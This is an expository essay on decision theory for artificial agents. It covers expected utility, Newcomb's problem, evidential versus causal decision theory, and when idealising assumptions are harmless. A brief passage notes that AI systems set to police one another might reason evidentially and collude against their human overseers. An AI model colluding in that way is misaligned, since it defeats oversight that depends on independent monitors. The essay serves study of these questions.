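# Simplifying and naive assumptions in decision theory for artificial agents

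## What does decision theory assume about the agent that decides?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, or does choose, among options whose outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists all use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent as anything capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person. The textbook version of this agent is heavily simplified. It chooses freely, thinks without using time or other resources, stands outside the situation it is reasoning about and has preferences that never conflict. Nobody believes that real agents are like this. Researchers who build or study artificial agents have still adopted much of this model, and they disagree about which of its simplifications are harmless in a machine and which lead to wrong conclusions.

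### Expected utility

The central idea came from gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat corresponded about how to split the stakes of a game that ends early, and Pascal proposed giving each player the average of what that player might have won, weighted by probability. But averaging money can lead to bad decisions. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that one ought not to risk one's last dollar on an even chance of two dollars if losing it means going hungry, although the average is the same either way. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, called utility, which grows more slowly the richer one is. Most decision theorists now use the word more broadly, for a measure of how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another.

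A decision problem in the standard layout has options, states and outcomes. The options are the things the agent can do. The states are facts outside its control that affect how things turn out, and an outcome is what results from a given option in a given state. Add a utility for each outcome and a probability for how likely it is, and the expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

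where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. The rule is to take the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone planning a long walk who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

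| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to reflect the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

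Gambles can be used to measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be equally happy with a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery giving a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's utility scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem concerns the pattern of preferences, so an agent could fit it without ever calculating an expected utility.

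### What people use the theory for

The oldest use of decision theory is normative, to work out what it would be rational for an agent to choose given what it believes and wants. Economists also use expected utility descriptively, to explain or predict what people choose, but it makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations. Those failures do not settle what people ought to do. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, the statistics blogger Jessica Hullman (2025) complains that critics who object that people are not rational conflate the two uses. Hullman defends the theory on the grounds that the ideal agent's score is an upper limit on how well anyone could do with the same information, and so a benchmark for real choices.

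Engineers also use decision theory to design machines that choose. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, records its large influence on automated planning, expert systems and computer vision. Decision theory also provides a standard for judging machines that already make consequential decisions, such as the sentencing and parole recommendations that Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) mention in their *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*.

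A more ambitious version of the design use comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, its researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence when a system may later meet situations its programmers never imagined. They cite an experiment in which a search program, expected to evolve an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They want an exact definition of the best available decision. They concede that no computer could run the procedure such a definition describes, but argue that someone who cannot say what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to write shortcuts for finding it in practice.

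The normative and design uses both depend on the phrase "on the supposition that the agent does A", which appeared in the formula without much comment. The phrase causes no trouble in the umbrella case, but it does in another, famous case.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing but left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is very reliable.

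| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should judge an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken it. P_A(o) is then an ordinary conditional probability. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, the figure that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, and count utility in dollars:

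- closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = 11,000

By this calculation, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff than two-boxing. With these prizes, its expected payoff is higher whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should judge an action by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the closed box, so the probability that the million is there, call it x, has to be the same in both lines:

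- closed box only: x × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (x × 1,001,000) + ((1 − x) × 1,000) = (x × 1,000,000) + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever x is. One-boxers reply that they are the ones who leave as millionaires, and two-boxers answer that the set-up rewards irrational people. The two sides have been arguing for over half a century.

MacDermott and colleagues express the difference using causal graphs. The evidential agent conditions on its decision, as an onlooker would on seeing it. The causal agent calculates as if an outside intervention had set its decision, cutting the decision's links to its usual causes, including whatever the predictor looked at. One can estimate the evidential quantity by recording what similar agents choose and what they get when they face the boxes, but estimating the causal quantity requires an experiment that assigns choices at random, in a way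 the predictor could not have foreseen.

In most everyday decisions the two rules agree, because the agent's choice is no evidence about the state of the world. For example, carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor indicates it. Some theorists are dissatisfied with both rules. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes both as failing to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem accurately.

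### The standard and the procedure

Defenders of CDT can grant that a rational person who expected to meet Newcomb's predictor would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, since the disposition would lead the predictor to put the million in. They can still hold that taking one box would be irrational when the moment came. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents this as a way of reconciling the two camps. It makes sense only if the standard for judging a choice differs from the procedure that produces it.

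Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which argues against a newer rival to both theories, explains the distinction with chess. The standard for having won is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. The player does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill does not use CDT or EDT in daily life, and says no human brain could handle the calculations.

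Someone designing a machine needs both a standard for judging decisions and a procedure for making them. A computer can't apply the standard directly in the time available, but without it the designer can't tell whether the procedure is working, or which rule of thumb should give way when two conflict. The best procedure by that standard may look nothing like the standard itself. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor inspects a program before filling the boxes. A programmer who judges every act strictly by its effects has good reason to write a program that one-boxes, because writing it that way causes the predictor to put the million in the box.

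These writers disagree about how closely the procedure should resemble the standard. Soares and Fallenstein want an ideal that artificial systems can approximate. MacAskill expects the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be far messier than any of the named theories, and to depend on the machine's world and computing resources. Some of the best-known arguments for expected utility do not settle the question. They aim to show that an agent whose behaviour does not fit the theory is disposed to accept sure losses. Jesse Clifton observes in a co-written forum post that this constrains only the agent's outward behaviour, so any procedure that produces suitable behaviour is allowed.

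### Three kinds of artificial agent

How much of a machine's decision procedure people can read depends on how it was built. The easiest case is a planner whose programmers list the options, enter the probabilities, assign a utility to each outcome and have the program pick the option with the highest expected utility. Many such systems use "decision networks", diagrams that link a decision to chance events and a payoff. Soares and Fallenstein note that these networks implicitly follow CDT, which anyone with the code can check.

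The programmers must supply a good deal of knowledge. A table that lists a six-egg omelette as the result of breaking a sound egg into the bowl depends on somebody knowing what eggs do. Shaffer considers this gap fatal, arguing that neither EDT nor CDT has a coherent way of giving probabilities to statements of the form "if I did this, that would happen", and that people working on machine planning should look elsewhere. Shaffer allows that the conclusion fails if someone finds such a way. Even if nobody does, a working planner needs only estimates good enough for its task, which is much less demanding than a complete theory of rational deliberation.

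A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its programmers write the learning rule, but they don't specify whether the trained system should one-box in Newcomb's problem. Q-learning, a common rule, keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action and corrects it after each attempt. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that the decision theory such a system ends up with depends on how it makes its learning updates, and that it may fit a theory in one domain without fitting it everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) provides some small-scale evidence that training influences the result. Simple, unmodified learners faced a version of Newcomb's problem and came to act on the maximum-expected-utility solution, which the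 paper distinguishes from causal decision theory. Their choice depended mostly on what the experimenters rewarded and how they structured the reward.

An LLM agent acts through a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, which chooses the next step and calls on tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its developers specify the training method, the instructions and the surrounding program that carries out the model's commands, but none of these is a decision procedure in the way that the planner's code is. A model instructed to maximise expected utility may write out a page of calculations, but whether those calculations determined its action remains an open question. Researchers therefore have to infer the procedure, mostly from behaviour, and one way they try to do so is by giving language models decision problems. This work resembles a long-standing use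 of decision theory that Buchak describes, the interpretive use, which infers what people believe and desire from what they do.

Inference of this kind requires more of a theory than design does. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) compares the two tasks to the logician's "for all" and "there exists". A designer needs a theory that fits at least one safe system, while someone who wants to predict AI systems in general needs one that fits whatever other people build, including systems whose inner workings nobody understands. There are still practical reasons to attempt such predictions. MacDermott and colleagues point to safety proposals in which several AI systems police one another, in the hope that none will cooperate with the rest against their human overseers. Systems that reason evidentially about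 near-copies of themselves might well cooperate.

### The assumptions in dispute

Hullman readily grants that complete information, well-defined preferences and unlimited cognitive capacity are all false of people in typical situations, and defends them as parts of a benchmark. The case for a machine has to be made afresh, because it can come out better or worse than the case for a person. Programmers can simply give a planner consistent preferences. On the other side, people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or highly accurate predictors of their behaviour, whereas anyone with access to a program's code or a network's weights can copy them or study them. Whether an assumption is harmless turns on whether the conclusion survives without it, and four assumptions cause most of the argument:

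- The choice is independent of whatever predicts it, so that the agent can hold every forecast of its behaviour fixed while it compares its options.
- The agent is not part of the world it models, and the two affect each other only through well-defined channels, with observations coming in and actions going out.
- Thinking is free, so that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, down to the remotest digit of π.
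- Preferences are complete and consistent: the agent can compare any two options, and if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.

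## What separates a simplifying assumption from a naive one?

All four of these assumptions are false of real agents, but that alone is a weak objection, because most useful models contain false statements. No slope is frictionless, but a physicist can learn a great deal about sliding blocks by assuming that one is. A better objection would be that replacing the assumption with a realistic one changes the answer.

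An idealisation is an assumption that people know is false of real agents but adopt anyway to make a model manageable. It is a simplifying assumption if the conclusion still holds, at least approximately, without it. It is a naive assumption if people treat it as harmless even though removing it changes the conclusion. ("Naive" also names a particular decision theory and describes choosers who ignore their own future choices when they plan.) Both definitions depend on the conclusion, so the same idealisation can be simplifying in one argument and naive in another.

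### False assumptions in economics

Economists have argued about this distinction for decades. In the 1940s, some objected that textbooks were wrong to say that business people set prices by comparing marginal cost with marginal revenue. Friedman (1966) answered in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience.

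Friedman's main example is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt². Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. The formula's error depends on the object's shape and the speed it reaches as well as on the pressure, so nobody can judge from the pressure alone whether it is close enough to zero. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather. It also works badly for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, although the air is thinner there.

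Another of Friedman's examples is an expert billiard player, whose shots one could predict by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion. No player does this, but the assumption works because anyone who couldn't get roughly the same results would not have become an expert. That is a good reason to trust the predictions for the kinds of shot that players must master to become experts, but it gives much less reason to trust them for the same player on a badly tilted table. Similarly, a program's success in training is evidence mainly about how it will behave in situations like those in training.

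Friedman also held that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that this runs together three types of assumption, which Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, explains using air resistance:

- A negligibility assumption is the claim that air resistance has too little effect on this fall to matter.
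- A domain assumption restricts the theory to falls in which air resistance has too little effect to matter.
- A heuristic assumption sets air resistance to zero for now, although it does matter, in the hope of putting it back later.

Musgrave argues that Friedman's dictum is false of all three. The formula works for the ball because the air makes no noticeable difference to it, and that assumption is true even though "there is no air" is false. Musgrave also conjectures that under criticism a negligibility assumption tends to turn into a domain assumption and then into a mere heuristic, without anyone noticing. This could happen to a theory of artificial agents. Its author might start by holding that limits on computing power make no difference, then say that the theory covers only agents for which they make no difference, and finally promise to add the limits in later work. By then the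 theory may imply very little about any machine that exists.

A factor can be negligible for one purpose and not for another. Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* gives the example of assuming that an economy has no foreign trade. If the aim is to predict inflation as accurately as central bankers expect, this assumption is more likely to be acceptable for the United States than for Finland, which depends more on trade. Mäki also separates why a modeller adopted an assumption from whether it does any harm. An economist may leave out trade to make the mathematics easier and later discover that it hardly mattered. But a sincere plan to include trade in the next version does little to justify the results of the current one.

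Roussos adds that an assumption in decision theory, unlike one in physics, can be justified on the ground that real agents ought to be as the model describes them. An economist can defend the assumption that preferences are consistent by arguing that people's departures from it are too small to matter, while a philosopher can defend it as a requirement of rationality. But some features of the standard model have neither defence. For example, its agents are certain of every mathematical truth, yet Roussos thinks it plainly wrong to call mathematicians irrational for not having known whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Such features are side effects of the mathematics, and anyone who uses the model to draw conclusions about real agents has to know which they are.

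### Weakening an assumption by degrees

The definitions suggest a way to test an assumption. We state the conclusion exactly, replace the assumption with a slightly weaker and more realistic one, and work out the conclusion again. We repeat this until the assumption is realistic or the conclusion no longer holds. The conclusion may hold throughout, or it may hold less strongly or in fewer cases as the assumption weakens. It may also reverse as soon as the assumption is even slightly false, which Roussos calls a "knife edge" result.

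Roussos gives an example from voting. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with most voters preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A. In simulations published in 1983, Gehrlein assumed that every ranking of the candidates was equally common among voters, and found that cycles became more likely as the electorate grew. Some people worried that democracy might be irrational, but real elections rarely produce cycles. Christian List later proved that certain systematic departures from Gehrlein's assumption, however slight, make the chance of a cycle shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. The worrying conclusion therefore depended on an assumption that had looked neutral.

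That assumption was numerical, so it already had intermediate degrees. For other assumptions, someone has to define them first. Economists used to assume either that one person's welfare can be fully compared with another's or that the two can't be compared at all. In 1970 Amartya Sen constructed a range of partly comparable cases and studied which results held at each point. Roussos doubts that philosophers will often be able to replace a model with a realistic one, since scientists frequently can't. Philosophers who can't should claim the conclusion only for the conditions under which they derived it.

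Some assumptions resist the test because they remove an essential part of a theory's structure, which no small adjustment can restore. An assumption that only changes a quantity, such as the amount of friction, can be relaxed a little at a time. But an agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide which calculation to do next, so a theory of that agent contains no account of how to decide. Replacing the unlimited computer with a very large one does not supply that account. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that traditional theories of rationality describe ideals no finite agent can reach. His objection is most serious if those theories leave out essential structure in this way.

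### How accurate must Newcomb's predictor be?

People often dismiss Newcomb's problem because no predictor is perfect. The test is easy to apply to this assumption because the predictor's accuracy is a number we can lower.

Let the closed box hold M dollars when it is full, and let the open box hold m dollars. In the usual version M is 1,000,000 and m is 1,000. Let p be the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT then gives these expected payoffs:

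- closed box only: p × M
- both boxes: (p × m) + ((1 − p) × (M + m)) = ((1 − p) × M) + m

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of one-boxing:

(2p − 1) × M − m

This is positive whenever p is greater than 1/2 + m/(2M), which gives the 50.05% threshold for the usual prizes.

Under CDT, two-boxing has an expected payoff m higher than one-boxing, however likely the million is to be in the box, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice.

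| Accuracy p | EDT: advantage of one-boxing | CDT: advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $999,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $199,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.51 | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

As the predictor in Newcomb's problem becomes less accurate, the evidential case for one-boxing weakens steadily, but it reverses only when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The causal case for two-boxing is the same at every level of accuracy. The two theories therefore disagree even when the predictor is right only 60% of the time, so perfect prediction is just a simplifying assumption. It is still better to state the problem with a figure such as 99%. With a perfect predictor, nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, and a reader might suspect that the argument depends on those outcomes being impossible.

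We can check other simplifications in the problem the same way. The calculation measures utility in dollars, although a second half-million is worth less to most people than the first. If utility is instead the square root of the amount won, the accuracy above which one-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT rises by less than one percentage point, to about 50.8%.

Changing the prizes can make a much bigger difference. If the open box holds $990,000 and the million stays as it was, EDT favours one-boxing by $10,000 when the predictor is perfect, but two-boxing by $10,000 when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Somebody who rounded 99% up to certainty would give an evidential agent the wrong advice, so perfect prediction is a naive assumption in this version.

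Using p for both the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and its accuracy about two-boxers also assumes that the two are equal, which they need not be. Let a be the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing when the agent is going to one-box, and b the chance that it forecasts one-boxing when the agent is going to take both. The evidential advantage of one-boxing is then (a − b) × M − m, so with the usual prizes EDT recommends one-boxing only if a exceeds b by more than 0.001. High overall accuracy therefore does not create Newcomb's problem unless the forecast varies with the choice. For example, if nine players in ten are one-boxers and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, it is right 90% of the time, but a and b are both 1. Every two-boxer then collects $1,001,000, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

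### Predicting, advising and designing

Roussos points out that people use the same mathematical model to explain behaviour and to guide it. An idealisation that is safe for one use may be unsafe for another. In the example of the walker, taking the umbrella was worth 5 whatever the weather. If r is the chance of rain, leaving it at home is worth 10 × (1 − r), so the walker should take it whenever r is above 0.5.

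Someone who uses this to predict behaviour will expect walkers to carry umbrellas whenever rain is more likely than not, and can check by watching them. If half of them forget, the prediction is bad even if the reasoning was good, and the assumption that people act on their calculations was naive. Friedman's standard is the right one when the aim is prediction.

Seeing walkers forget their umbrellas doesn't refute the advice to take one, because they would still have been better off with it. Advice depends on which option is best. The walker should still take the umbrella even if the forecast of 0.6 is too high by almost 0.1, so treating the forecast as exact does little harm for this purpose. Advice still requires some prediction, since, as Friedman notes, any policy recommendation rests on a prediction of what the policy would bring about. The adviser has to be right about the consequences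 of the options, but not about which one people will pick.

Designers, unusually, can sometimes make an idealisation true. Roussos mentions architects' models, which at first represent a building that doesn't exist yet, then become the construction team's instructions and the standard for judging the team's work. A programmer does much the same when writing consistent preferences into a planner.

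But the assumption has to hold wherever people use the finished system. Suppose an engineer tests a robot in a wet month, when the chance of rain never falls below 0.6, and saves effort by having it take an umbrella every day. The robot will choose correctly throughout the test but wrongly in a dry summer. The adviser, by contrast, only had to get one day right. And when a system's behaviour comes from training, its makers have to find out whether the assumption holds, just as someone making a prediction does.

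### Agents that nobody could build

Much theoretical work on AI safety concerns agents that would need an impossible amount of computing power. Its defenders call this unbounded analysis, and their central example is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. There are finitely many continuations, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but far too many for any computer to search. Shannon then turned to methods a real machine could use, such as looking a few moves ahead and scoring each position by counting each side's pieces.

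The perfect method was useful even though no one could run it, because it showed what kind of work playing chess is. Edgar Allan Poe lacked that understanding when he wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued correctly that a person was hidden inside, but he also thought that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no particular move follows necessarily from a position on the board. A search through all the possible moves overcomes this difficulty.

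Having to describe a program, even one that nobody could run, also exposes undefined terms. For example, a philosopher could write a formal-looking paper about an agent that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". A programmer who tried to implement the agent would get stuck on calculating ideal goodness and realise that the paper had never defined it.

If unlimited computing power would not be enough to solve a problem, a real computer won't solve it either, so a proof that something is impossible for unbounded agents tends to hold for real ones too. This requires that the extra power only helps. Two unbounded agents that are each trying to simulate the other could run into a difficulty that a slower pair would never meet. A proof that something is possible carries over much less well. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's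 paper, and getting there required new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

Defenders of unbounded analysis admit that it can go wrong by simplifying away the hard part of a problem. Suppose the question is how an agent could sensibly approve a successor, such as a rewritten version of itself, that will keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly. But the agent would have to be bigger than the successor to do this, so the solution would not cover a successor as capable as the agent. Simulation also avoids the hard part, which is how to trust a system whose exact actions one can't foresee. The defenders recommend turning whatever the simplification removed into a new requirement, which here means looking for a solution in which the agent approves its successor without knowing exactly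 what it will do.

Theorists can also hide the hard part of a problem in a term they never specify. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. The definition is complete as long as only observations and actions can pass between the agent and its environment. But a real machine could drop an anvil on its own hardware. A theorist might add a term for the expected utility of everything that damages or alters the agent, but this doesn't solve the problem unless the theorist explains how to calculate that term. A paper that was very easy to write may have either failure.

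### Disputes over what carries across

Wentworth (2018), in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, thinks critics make too much of unrealistic premises. A proof needs a definite setting, and mathematicians often choose stronger assumptions than necessary to keep the proof short. Wentworth's example is a theorem about functions that are continuous, always increase when an input increases, and ignore the order of their inputs. All such functions can be rewritten as addition, as multiplication of positive numbers can by taking logarithms. If one drops the condition that the function always increases, a version of the theorem still holds, with vectors in place of numbers. Wentworth believes much the same is true of the requirement in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent have preferences over every possible state of the world.

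One commenter objected that whether the weaker theorems keep the central idea "is exactly what is at issue". The commenter wrote that anybody can look up the proof of the strong version, while the weak version is usually supported only by hand-waving. In this case, however, Robert Aumann had published a version of utility theory in 1962 that does not require an agent to be able to compare every pair of options. Another commenter read it and concluded that the main drawback was that the agent's utility function is no longer unique. The commenter considered this minor and counted the case in Wentworth's favour.

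A different reply was that a theorem can still hold after small changes to its assumptions and yet fail in practice. The example was Aumann's agreement theorem, according to which, roughly, two rational people who began with the same beliefs and know each other's current opinions cannot go on disagreeing. People obviously do go on disagreeing. Someone answered that the theorem works all the time, for instance when your girlfriend tells you her university is holding an event and you believe her. Another commenter agreed that it works where people trust each other, but said that it fails across deep ideological divides, where it would have been interesting. In Musgrave's terms, a negligibility assumption had become a domain assumption that excluded the important cases.

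The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a broader version of the question in a September 2018 forum post called "Realism about rationality", which asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation. Fitness is essential to biology, but it depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings, so biologists have no simple formula for it. Ngo suspected that rationality was like fitness, and that people who expected a neat theory of it were mistaken. Ngo later described the disagreement as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems that people are worried about. This amounts to asking whether conclusions that hold at the limit also hold some distance short of it.

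One reply compared two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that the planets move in circles and the other saying that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but whoever eventually finds the answer will be its intellectual descendant. Ngo responded that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that people trying to work out what makes a start-up succeed would do better by experimenting than by writing ever more elegant equations.

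Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that rationality might well be closer to fitness, but argued that this mattered little, because biologists needed the theory of evolution even though they cannot calculate an organism's fitness. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked more specifically whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build further layers on it. A programmer who writes "x + y" can rely on getting the sum without thinking about circuits, and modern software depends on many such layers. An imprecise theory supports conclusions about things very close to it, but not several layers away.

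*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, breaks Shah's argument into three premises: imprecise theories are very hard to use two or more levels up, real AI systems are at least that far above the mathematics of rational agents, and that mathematics will always be imprecise. The page suggests that Demski would deny the third. It also reports his view that knowing how to build agents from the ground up would help people predict, at least roughly, AI systems built in other ways. But it raises the possibility that even a precise theory would be hard to apply to systems built without it, which matters a good deal for agents made from language models. Ngo has since changed his mind and now endorses something very close to realism about rationality.

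In a 2023 exchange, forum contributors discussed what kind of idealisation is typical in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. One contributor compared the field's idealisations to those in Newtonian mechanics, where students start with frictionless surfaces and simple orbits before moving on to realistic cases. Another thought non-Euclidean geometry was a better comparison. On this view, the field explores a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist, and much of the decision-making there surprisingly turns out to have counterparts in our world. A third contributor objected that some work in the field makes no such assumptions, and that a major goal is to find theories that don't need them.

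The comparisons with friction and geometry set different standards. Someone who leaves out friction should be able to say what happens when it is put back. A geometer studying a strange space doesn't have to do this, but must show that the space is like ours in the relevant way before using a theorem about it as evidence about ours. The assumption of a perfect predictor can meet the friction standard, which is the stricter one, at least with Newcomb's usual prizes. The assumption that agents know their own source code needs a separate argument.

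The same disagreement came up again when *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) said it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to this work. An anonymous commenter replied that humans and existing AI models are both somewhat agent-like, that experiments on the models are cheap, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be reliable about more powerful systems. The commenter also argued that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. Even a correct result can be useless in practice. For example, a proof that an algorithm's running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem does not help if even small problems require more computation than anyone has available.

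A commenter called aysja replied that many foundational ideas, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity, had come from thinking rather than experiment, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic responded that such ideas lasted because scientists went on to test them and threw out the versions that failed. Both accounts can be true, since an idea can come from pure thought and still need checking. A few lines of algebra were enough to check the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor, but finding out whether a trained neural network resembles the agent in the model requires examining the network or observing what it does.

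## Can a choice be treated as independent of whatever predicts it?

With Newcomb's usual prizes, the predictor's exact accuracy hardly matters. EDT and CDT disagree because CDT compares an agent's options as if the choice came from outside the situation and had no causes of its own, even though the predictor studies those causes to make its prediction.

### Choice as an intervention

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both its act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the closed box, and the act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff. No arrow joins the act to the prediction, and the two usually match only because the predisposition causes both.

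The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word "do" to separate observing an act from imposing it. P(full | one-box) is the probability that the closed box is full given that the agent one-boxes. P(full | do(one-box)) is the probability that it would be full if something outside the system made the agent one-box. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains such interventions with equations. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To intervene on the act, one deletes the act's equation and writes the chosen act into all the others. This removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act and leaves the prediction as it was. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

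- P(full | one-box) = 0.99, but P(full | two-box) = 0.01
- P(full | do(one-box)) = P(full | do(two-box))

Cutting the arrow gives a sensible answer in many cases. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. The cancer affects 1% of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Let d be the lesion's rate among smokers minus its rate among non-smokers. The agent's estimated chance of cancer is 0.98 × d higher given that it smokes than given that it doesn't, so a simple evidential calculation recommends giving up smoking once d is above about 0.001. That seems absurd, since giving up doesn't remove the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, because do(smoke) leaves the lesion as it was. Some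 versions of EDT also recommend smoking, on the ground that an agent that has noticed its own craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, but these versions take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

So the cut is harmless if the thing correlated with the choice is a lesion. One-boxers have to explain why a predictor is different.

### Can agents predict their own choices?

Some philosophers defend a stronger kind of independence, in which an agent cannot have a probability for an act while deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi later summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

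One argument starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they will accept on it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why this method fails for one's own current options. Suppose an agent is considering an offer worth $10 to it, and somebody proposes a side bet that pays $5 if the agent accepts the offer. The side bet raises the value of accepting to $15, so the agent's response doesn't measure how likely it thought it was to accept. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that this shows only that bets are a poor measure of such probabilities, which might still exist.

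Alan Hájek also objected that, on Levi's view, someone who thinks at noon that there is an even chance of choosing red wine at dinner would lose that probability on starting to deliberate and regain one afterwards. If someone is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he chooses Iraq, he could not say how likely she is to worry. Hájek added that it would be odd if onlookers could predict the choice but the agent could not, since the agent has more evidence about its own mind.

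Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at another figure. To illustrate the difference between agents and onlookers, they imagine the owner of a guest house asking whether you will have toast today, and also whether you expect to order it. The only sensible way to answer the second question is to answer the first. While you are deciding, the question of what you will do becomes the question of what you should do.

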